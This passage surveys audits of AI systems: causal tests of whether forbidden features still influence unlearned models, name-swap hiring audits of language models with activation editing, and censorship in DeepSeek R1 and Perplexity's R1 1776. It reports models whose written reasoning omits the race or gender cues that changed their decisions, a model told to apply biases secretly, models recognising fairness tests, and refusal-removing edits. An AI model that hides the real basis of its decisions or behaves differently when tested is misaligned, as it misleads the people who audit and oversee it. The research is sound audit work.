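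When an unlearned model is retrained on the forgotten data, its recovery is hard to interpret without a reference, because any model can learn from that data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) therefore also retrains a model that never saw the data. The paper's best unlearning method stayed close to this reference throughout. Low recovery can also mean that unlearning has broken the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed, whereas a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Relearning results therefore need to be read alongside a test of general ability.

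### Testing whether a feature still has influence

*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) begins with a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model uses income, credit score, precise location and commute distance, which the lender computes from location and workplace. A new policy forbids using precise location, so the developer removes its direct effect. When an applicant moves house, the model ignores the new location, but the resulting change in commute distance still changes the predicted risk.

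CAFÉ is a test for this kind of influence. It needs only black-box access to the model, data on how the inputs vary, and a causal graph that the auditor supplies. In the graph, an arrow from location to commute distance means a change in location can change the commute. Location and income are related only through a common cause, so there is no arrow between them, and income stays fixed when the test changes the location.

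The auditor picks two values of the feature, θ₀ and θ₁, such as a central and a suburban location, and creates pairs of inputs for each applicant x. In the direct pair, only the location differs. In the total pair, the auditor also recalculates every input downstream of location. In a channel pair, the auditor recalculates only the inputs along one chosen path. If M is the model's prediction, the three kinds of influence are

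direct(x) = M(x with θ₁, direct) − M(x with θ₀, direct)

total(x) = M(x with θ₁, total) − M(x with θ₀, total)

channel(x) = M(x with θ₁, channel) − M(x with θ₀, channel) − direct(x)

To recalculate an input, CAFÉ estimates from data how that input depends on its causes, and keeps each person's deviation from the estimate. Suppose the applicant's commute from the central location is 10 km, 2 km more than the estimate of 8 km. If the estimate for the suburb is 25 km, CAFÉ uses 27 km, which is 17 km more than the actual commute. If each kilometre adds 0.2 points to the predicted risk, the total influence is 17 × 0.2 = 3.4 points. The direct influence is zero, so all 3.4 points come through commute distance.

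The overall score is the absolute average of the total influence:

I = (1/n) × Σ |total(x)|

The model passes if I is at most δ, a tolerance that the auditor or a governing policy sets. Mazhar and Galhotra used a δ of zero in their experiments. They resampled the test cases 1,000 times and reported influence if the 5th percentile of the resulting scores was above zero. With a larger δ, CAFÉ compares the estimate of I itself with δ, which is less strict than an equivalence test.

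### Failures that existing checks missed

Mazhar and Galhotra compared CAFÉ with existing checks on Insurance and ALARM, two benchmark networks with known causal links. For each network they tested 60 models that the feature still influenced after unlearning, including 15 retrained without it. They also tested 15 clean controls, which used neither the feature nor anything downstream of it.

Direct-input checks change or shuffle only the feature. Backdoor adjustment uses the causal graph to estimate an average effect from observed data. Statistical parity compares predictions between groups. Attribute inference tests whether the feature can be predicted from the model's output. The table gives the share of models each check flagged, first for Insurance and then for ALARM.

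| Check | Retrained without the feature | All 60 models with influence | Clean controls (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-input checks | 0% / 0% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 0% |
| Backdoor adjustment | 47% / 0% | 50% / 2% | 0% / 7% |
| Statistical parity | 27% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Attribute inference | 13% / 7% | 27% / 12% | 33% / 13% |
| CAFÉ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

In the retrained models, 84% of the feature's influence on Insurance and 93% on ALARM remained through other inputs, yet every one of these models would have passed the direct-input checks. Statistical parity and attribute inference also produced false positives, because they measure correlation. If a model uses an input that shares a cause with the forbidden feature, its predictions will correlate with the feature without depending on it.

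CAFÉ also ranked features by their residual influence, ordering pairs correctly 92% of the time on Insurance and 93% on ALARM. Guessing would give 50%, and the existing checks reached at most 71%. These benchmarks favour CAFÉ somewhat because it received the correct graph, which an auditor of a real system rarely has.

For a more realistic test, Mazhar and Galhotra used census data to predict income and gave CAFÉ only a rough ordering of the variables, from demographics and education to family status and employment. When they retrained the model without education, an estimated 32% of education's influence remained. When they removed sex instead, an estimated 94% of its influence remained, mainly because another column recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife. The true effects are unknown, so these percentages hold only under the ordering they gave.

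A single score can still mislead, because a feature can affect the same person's prediction through two routes that cancel out. In one constructed case, the routes contributed +0.53 and −0.50, so a test with a tolerance slightly above the net effect of 0.03 would have passed a model that still relied heavily on the feature. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra found a similar pattern in real data on drug use. Education lowered the predicted risk through conscientiousness and raised it through extraversion, and the two effects nearly cancelled. A small change in the population could stop them from cancelling.

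Unlearning can also move influence from one group to another. In another constructed case, one method reduced the average influence by 30% but raised the influence on a previously barely affected group from 0.07 to 0.28. Auditors can detect this by calculating the score separately for groups named in advance, which needs no further queries to the model.

### Errors in the causal graph

CAFÉ cannot discover the causal graph from the model's predictions, so its result depends on the links the auditor declares. If the auditor wrongly draws an arrow from location to income, CAFÉ changes the applicant's income along with the location, and a model that properly uses income gives a different prediction. The test counts this difference as an effect of location and raises a false alarm. When Mazhar and Galhotra added such a link to an input that the clean controls used, CAFÉ flagged 93% of the controls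 on Insurance and 80% on ALARM.

A missing link has the opposite effect. If the auditor leaves out the arrow from location to commute distance, CAFÉ holds the commute fixed, finds no influence and passes the model. In the benchmarks, deleting the link to the feature's most influential direct effect did not hide any failure, because other declared routes still carried some influence. The lending example has only one route, so omitting a single link hides the influence.

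Mazhar and Galhotra therefore advise auditors to include a link when in doubt. A false alarm leads to a review, and the channel scores show which link caused it. The auditor can then check whether the data support that link. In the benchmarks, a statistical test rejected every superfluous link and only 3% of true ones. But the test does not detect links that point the wrong way, and a weak true link may look unsupported.

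The experiments did not include deliberately deceptive errors. A developer who wants to pass the test has a reason to leave links out of the graph, so an outsider should review it beforehand. The reviewer can check some of the links against the developer's code, which shows which inputs the system computes from others.

### When an indirect route is legitimate

CAFÉ counts a forbidden feature's influence by any route as a failure. Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge that research on causal fairness treats some routes as permissible. The right approach depends on why the feature is forbidden.

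If the lender has to stop using precise location for privacy reasons, commute distance is suspect because the lender computes it from the location and it may help reveal where the applicant lives. If the aim is to stop the lender treating neighbourhoods differently, a long commute may still be relevant, since travel costs leave borrowers with less money wherever they live. CAFÉ gives the same score in both cases.

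To obtain a clean control for sex in the census experiment, Mazhar and Galhotra retrained the model without sex or any later variable in their ordering, including education, employment and working hours. This ban on every route left little from which to predict income. A less drastic solution would keep only the part of each input that sex does not explain, and CAFÉ would accept this if the estimates were right. But a lender using such a model would partly ignore a fall in a woman's income after a career break, even though the fall affects her ability to repay.

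An auditor can exclude a legitimate route from the measured influence by holding its intermediate feature fixed and recalculating the other downstream inputs. In the lending example, the measured influence of location would then be zero. CAFÉ's channel scores cannot simply replace this step, because channels may share inputs and their scores may not add up to the total.

Developers need to justify such exceptions before the test, as they do the tolerance, or they could excuse any proxy after seeing the result. For example, the values "husband" and "wife" in the census column on family relationships reveal the applicant's sex. A lender might defend the column because marriage affects a household's finances, but replacing both values with "married" would keep the financial information without stating the applicant's sex.

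## Race and gender in hiring decisions by language models

Employers increasingly use language models to screen résumés. Removing race and sex from a résumé is harder than dropping a column from census data, because a name, a pronoun or a college in the free text can suggest either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software.

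An employer could respond to such claims by instructing the model to ignore race and sex, or a developer could remove information about race and sex from the model's activations. Researchers have tested both remedies with a method first used on human employers.

### The paired-résumé test

In a paired-résumé test, researchers submit applications that are alike except for a detail that signals race or sex, usually the name, and compare the responses. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

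Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so these gaps offset each other in the average.

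An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so field studies compare averages between groups, as the trial of pretrial risk scores did. A language model can judge both versions with no memory of the first. If its answers don't vary between identical runs, the researcher sees both the actual decision and the reference decision for a single applicant.

Gao and colleagues used this advantage to test 14 models on real US job postings. Each model answered yes or no to 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively White or Black name. Pairs with two identical answers contribute nothing to the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the number of all pairs, then

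gap = (b − c) / n

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, compares b with c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 2.1 points in favour of White names and χ² was about 186. The name changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names, but its decision changed in about 15% of pairs. Some of these changes may be unrelated to race, since two White names could also receive different answers.

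GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model to significantly favour White names or men. The newer models either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap by race, and most favoured women. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor. GPT-5.4 mini's racial gap was 0.14 points, and the sample was large enough for the model to pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 1 point. Passing this test would establish near-equal treatment for one short prompt and one kind of decision.

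New York City employers who use automated hiring tools must publish a different measure, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, calculated such ratios for 801 real applicants to teaching jobs in Texas, whom GPT-3.5 had scored from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than White applicants if only a 5 counted as selection, and lower rates if a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and even a precise ratio could not separate the influence of race from differences in qualifications.

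Gaebler and colleagues then changed the names, pronouns and other signals in the same applications. All eight models they tested rated women moderately higher than men, and most rated minority candidates higher than White ones. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in an extended test of 11 models, where the differences were often just a few percentage points.

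### Instructions against bias

In an early test of the first remedy, an instruction nearly removed the gap. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 short descriptions of people and asked it to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from job offers to visas. They varied age, race and gender, which produced 9,450 prompts, and measured how much each attribute changed the log odds of a yes. Without an instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and disfavoured older people.

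Two instructions worked especially well. One told the model that discrimination was illegal, and the other also asked it to imagine the profile without any protected characteristics. The average effect fell to about 0.15 on the log-odds scale. The new decisions correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

An effect of 0.15 is small, but if the comparison person has a 50% chance of a yes, it raises the chance to about 54%. That difference is larger than the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues measured among employers. Tamkin and colleagues cautioned that longer documents, such as résumés, might change the results. Gaebler and colleagues used such documents, and the disparities persisted when they told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines.

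### Company details and selective hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They changed the names and pronouns on about 110 real résumés from information technology and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and the main results are averages over the four.

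In the simple setting, the racial gap was at most about 2 points in all four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from almost nothing to between 6 and 9 points.

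Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview, though for this test Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points, and for some combinations of model, context and instruction they reached 15. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

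The simple setting may have hidden a preference that the models already had. The open-weight models accepted 86–95% of candidates in the simple setting and 40–83% in the realistic one. A model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. Karvonen and Marks's data do not show how much of the increase in preference comes from the added details and how much from the lower acceptance rate. Employers should therefore test an instruction at the acceptance rate they will use.

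Hiding applicants' names is not enough to neutralise the influence of race and gender. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés, listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, mostly White institutions in the same cities. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from applications barely changed the disparities in selection rates, and that models could still accurately infer race and gender.

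Name-swap tests can miss the influence of race on a hiring decision. If software deletes names before the model reads a résumé, the test will find no influence, even if race still affects the decision through other details in the résumé.

### What written reasons leave out

Many language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not reveal the influence of race or gender on a decision. Karvonen and Marks examined the chains of thought of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in settings where these models showed a significant racial or gender gap. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

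They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning mode, in a setting where it recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10–11 points more often. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it acknowledged neither in its reasoning for any of them. One résumé described about 20 years of mainly military and government experience. The model called the candidate's skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but gave the same background as a reason for rejection when the name was Todd Baker.

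Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that affect a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasoning. One language model reads a few sample applications and lists factors that might matter. The software then creates versions of each application with and without each factor and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports a factor as an unstated bias if the factor significantly changes decisions but is cited in the model's reasoning in at most 30% of the pairs where the decisions differ.

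Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, they found unstated effects of gender in five models and of race in five. These effects were typically about 3 to 5 points and always favoured women and Black candidates. In the loan task, a sentence about religious affiliation raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for members of minority religions by 3.7 points. The model mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

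Models sometimes mention such factors. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's initial responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But mentioning a factor does not show that it affected the decision, and Grok's responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant.

As a positive control, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply biases secretly. Their method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and missed six because it wrongly classified related wording as an admission of bias. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly excluded all 40 cases. The method can still find only factors that a person or model has suggested.

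An omission does not always make the reasoning false, because some pairs may get different decisions because of ordinary variation between runs. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports that changing demographic details altered hiring shortlists about as much as rerunning the same model on the same CVs, and less than that for GPT-6.1 Sol. But chance alone would not produce a consistent 10-point gap, and Claude's reasoning did not mention the cause in any of the 63 cases.

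### Moving activations to the midpoint

The instructions left the model's information about race and gender in place and relied on the model to disregard it. Karvonen and Marks's second remedy, affine concept editing, treats race and gender as directions in the space of possible activations and tries to remove the differences along them.

To find the race direction, they ran the model on Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic prompts and, at each layer of the network, averaged the activations for White and for Black people. Call these averages r₊ and r₋. They took the difference, divided each of its components by that component's standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction u. The target is the midpoint between the two groups along u:

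b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

The dot stands for the dot product, which measures how far an activation lies along u. As the model processes a résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

This moves v to the midpoint along u and leaves it unchanged in every perpendicular direction. The edit applies to every token at every layer, for the race and gender directions together.

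Suppose an activation has only two components, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 7.8 and 2.8 along u, and the midpoint b is 5.3. Now suppose one résumé produces the activation (7, 4) under a White name and (3, 1) under a Black name. These lie at 8.0 and 3.0 along u. The edit subtracts 2.7u from the first and adds 2.3u to the second. Both become (4.84, 2.38), so the rest of the network can no longer distinguish the two versions from this activation.

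They match exactly only because the difference between them lies along u. If the Black name had produced (3, 2) instead, the edit would have moved it to (4.36, 3.02), and the two versions would still differ. Real activations have thousands of components, so a trace of race could remain in many other directions. Dividing by the standard deviations can also tilt u away from the line between the group averages, and then even the averages differ after the edit. The formula therefore does not guarantee that race has stopped affecting the decision.

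In the résumé tests, the edit worked much better than instructions. In the same realistic settings, the edit left gaps in the four open-weight models that were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had derived the race direction from a separate dataset unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the college gap was at least partly about race, not only the colleges' reputations.

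The table shows the side effects. General ability is the score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for all candidates combined.

| Model | General ability: before / after | Acceptance, simple setting: before / after | Acceptance, realistic setting: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% / 79.8% | 86.9% / 85.5% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
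| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% / 75.2% | 95.2% / 94.9% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% / 76.2% | 92.8% / 94.6% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% / 69.5% | 85.6% / 84.9% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

General ability fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A simpler edit, which sets the activation's position along u to zero instead of the midpoint, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

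Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias. That cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Even if race and gender had each produced a gap of 12 points, the most favoured group, Black women, would have had an acceptance rate of about 65.5% before the edit, which is lower than the 67.0% average for all candidates after it. The edit must also have made the model more likely to accept candidates in general, and an employer would notice that even if all groups benefited equally.

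Whether a gap of up to 2.5 points counts as neutralised depends on the tolerance, which Karvonen and Marks did not set. A 2.5-point gap would be slightly larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among large employers, though the models accept a much higher share of candidates. The gap is also a signed average, so changes in individual decisions may cancel out.

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on Black and White candidates, only on men and women, and only with résumés from one field. Their prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions. They did not test age, disability or other protected characteristics, or cues such as dialect. The edit requires white-box access, so an employer who uses a closed model through its public interface cannot apply it. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so the original gap would return if somebody ran the model without the edit.

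### How the audit's design affects the result

Karvonen and Marks's results all concern interviews, and a model's bias can differ between outputs. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, created twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average salary estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. By contrast, most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' test favoured women when deciding whom to call back. A remedy that closes a gap in interview decisions may therefore leave a gap in salary estimates.

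The choice of cues also affects the results. Keita and colleagues' male and female résumés differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. The recommendations described women as warmer, but this mostly reflected the words the researchers had put in the résumés.

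An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

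The order of the candidates affected the rankings. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a position on average (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. An audit that always listed one group first could mistake the order effect for discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by placing each group in each position equally often.

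Giving the four candidates different qualifications also made the rankings look like ordinary work. When all four had the same profile and differed only in their names, the models tied them every time, as they did when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties are therefore no evidence that a model ignores race in realistic comparisons. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones.

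When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions as a check, candidates with Black names at first seemed to receive lower ratings. But the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, these averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. Paired tests are meant to prevent this error, but it can easily return when researchers use only part of a balanced design.

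### What the planted control and the exclusion show

Vohra and Ravikiran checked that their rankings could reveal a bias by planting disparities of known size in the triage data. On a standardised scale, they estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the confidence intervals included zero. The largest ranking penalty in the charity study was 0.067 of a position, or about 0.06 on this scale. The positive control therefore shows that the method detects large disparities, but not that it would detect one as small as the penalty in the charity study.

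Vohra and Ravikiran used an equivalence test to check whether any hiring gap between Black and White names was smaller than the published penalty of 0.067 positions. Their first sample, 150 groups of four candidates, was too small because it could rule out only effects above 0.174 positions, so they added 600 groups. The combined estimate of the gap was 0.008 positions, and the 90% confidence interval ruled out any gap above 0.052. The data therefore exclude a hiring penalty as large as the published one.

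The researchers did not collect extra rankings for lending or triage. The standard errors in those fields were 0.047 and 0.083 positions, so the 90% intervals extended about 0.077 and 0.137 either side of the estimate. Neither interval could have fit within a tolerance of 0.067, even if the estimate had been exactly zero. The rankings neither showed a penalty of the published size in those two fields nor ruled one out. The one-at-a-time ratings were more precise and ruled out an advantage as large as the published one in all three fields.

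The tolerance was based on the charity study's finding rather than on a judgement about harm, so passing shows only that the hiring penalty is smaller than the one in that study. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, which left plenty of room for a gap, and the gap by race was only −0.2 points. But the prompts were short, with no company description and no rule about selecting the top 10%, so the study cannot show whether these newer models would pass Karvonen and Marks's realistic test.

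### Checking one decision at a time

A rejected applicant may care less about the average gap than about whether race or sex changed their own result. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes an audit for individual decisions that needs only black-box access and two queries. The first query scores the application x as it stands. The second scores x′, a copy in which the auditor has set the protected attributes and their known proxies to the values of the more successful group. The influence on this decision is

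Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

where s is the score. The audit flags the decision if one score is above the threshold for acceptance and the other is below it. In Barach's example, a person scored 28.1 and was rejected, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced after the change.

Barach tested the method on two simple statistical models, not on language models. One predicted high income from census data, as a stand-in for hiring, and the other predicted a low-risk rating for criminal defendants. In the census data, the protected attributes changed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% were rejections that would otherwise have been acceptances. The size of Δ identified changed decisions with a score of 0.963, where guessing would score 0.5. This result is partly circular, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes between the same two queries.

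The audit also uses a simpler model of the scoring system to explain how many points each protected attribute contributes. In the example, it attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to 21.5, but the two queries differ by about 38 points, so this explanation accounts for little more than half of the influence the audit measured.

The audit's main limitation is that it changes only the proxies someone has listed. When Barach reversed every flagged decision in the census data, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below the usual standard of 0.80. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which the audit treats as legitimate qualifications even though they correlate with the protected attributes.

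To use this method on a language model, the auditor would also have to repeat both queries many times, because answers can vary between runs. They would have to find every relevant cue in the text as well. If the second version of a résumé has a new name but still lists Morehouse College, both versions carry the same signal of race, and its influence cancels out of Δ.

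## Chinese state censorship in open-weight models

Audits of political censorship, like audits of hiring, can only find the influences that somebody thought to test for. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights, run it and modify it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt report in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* that a model must pass government tests of its adherence to "core socialist values" before a company can legally offer it in mainland China. Here the decision is the answer a user receives, and the influence is the Chinese state's effect on that answer.

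### Refusals, official answers and omissions in DeepSeek-R1

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. They drew candidates from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. This filter separates political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. The two are otherwise easy to confuse, because one of the American models also censored about 83% of the prompts in an earlier public collection on topics sensitive in China.

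R1 skipped its reasoning on these prompts. It gave a stock answer favourable to China 97.3% of the time and refused outright 2.7% of the time. One stock answer was that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship.

The researchers kept only the prompts that R1 censored, so the collection can't be used to measure how often it censors. To measure that, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. But when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects, they found no censorship. The model also still contained the information. When they prompted R1 in a way that made it reason first, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the original prompts.

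Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions by asking R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from articles the Chinese authorities had suppressed. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), words from the topic appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer.

These rates are far lower than those in *R1dacted*, probably in part because the test detects only missing words. An answer that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan would pass because it still contains the word "Taiwan". But the test can also count a paraphrase as an omission. Qiu and colleagues found no such omissions on 20 topics unrelated to China, but zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Their better evidence is that answers on the unrelated topics kept significantly more of the topic words overall.

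They also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. Words such as "objective" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's answer. However, V3 is a doubtful standard for an uncensored answer, since it censored 13.4% of the prompts in *R1dacted*.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

On 18 February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. Perplexity promised "uncensored, unbiased, and factual information" in its announcement, quoted in TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise these topics and used it to select 40,000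 user prompts in several languages for the retraining.

eWeek describes one of the company's examples, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan, whereas R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese export bans.

Perplexity tested the general claim with over 1,000 questions in several languages. Its model page for *R1 1776* says that human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This was a better measure than counting refusals because it could also detect stock answers. But a fixed set of questions covers only the topics its writers expected, and the result applies only to the version of the model that answered them.

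Naseh and colleagues later sent all 10,030 of their prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no censored answers. If the prompts were independent, the true censorship rate for similar prompts would be at most about 0.03%.

An uncensored answer can still be wrong. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers used two OpenAI models as judges to compare the accuracy of R1 1776's answers with those the original R1 gave when made to reason first. One judge rated the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The retraining may therefore have replaced some evasions with errors, although the judges' accuracy on these subjects is uncertain.

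### A search for refused topics

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 audit of R1 1776 that didn't use a fixed list of questions. The audit software gets a model to name topics it might avoid, then checks separately whether it refuses requests about them. The software uses each refused topic as a starting point for finding more.

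As a positive control, they ran the search on Tulu 3, whose developers have published its safety training data. The search found 83% of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse, and asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77%. Asking a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, however, did not reveal the China-related topics that the search found, so a method that detects openly documented refusals may still miss political ones.

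Rager and colleagues then compared two versions of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776, an uncompressed one that stores each weight in 16 bits and a compressed one that uses 8. The compressed version refused to discuss ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese government, while the uncompressed version refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, for instance, the compressed version declined to answer and the uncompressed version described the protests.

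Perplexity's own service had the same problem. One of its engineers confirmed that the service had been running a compressed version, which censored much more than the uncompressed version the company had evaluated during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the release. If Naseh and colleagues sent their prompts after that date, their clean result is consistent with this account.

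The cause is unclear. Perplexity's retraining may have changed many weights only slightly, and rounding them to fewer bits may have undone part of the change. In that case, the retraining would have offset the censorship without removing it.

The audit counted a topic as refused only if the model failed on at least half of the requests about it, so the uncompressed version could still have refused some of them. It also did not look for stock answers, which made up almost all of the censorship that Naseh and colleagues found in R1.

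The two groups also disagree about the DeepSeek model from which Perplexity made the 70-billion-parameter version. Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of China-related topics, but Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers to their prompts. Different questions and criteria may explain part of the difference. The model is a student of R1 and could have inherited the censorship, as students can inherit other traits. A small number of censored training examples can be enough. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, their student model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

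### Testing the version people use

Perplexity's test may have been accurate for the model it examined, but its customers were using a different version. Adding more questions to the test would not have solved this, because a larger sample only reduces uncertainty about the version tested.

A hosted service can differ from the downloadable model in other ways too. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves. The same model was much stricter on its official website, presumably because the operator had added filters. Auditors would miss this extra censorship if they tested only the downloaded weights, and would wrongly attribute it to the weights if they tested only the website.

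People who download a model may not use the tested version either. The model page for R1 1776 lists 12 compressed versions. An auditor can show which version a result covers by publishing the settings, any system prompt and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight file. For a hosted service, the auditor also needs to send test questions through the same route as ordinary users and repeat them after each update.

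### Uncensored models that still take sides

Many people now download "uncensored" models that volunteers have edited to stop them refusing. The usual edit, called abliteration, changes the weights to remove the activation direction associated with refusal. It resembles the edit that removed race and gender differences in the hiring tests, but it targets refusals in general rather than political opinions.

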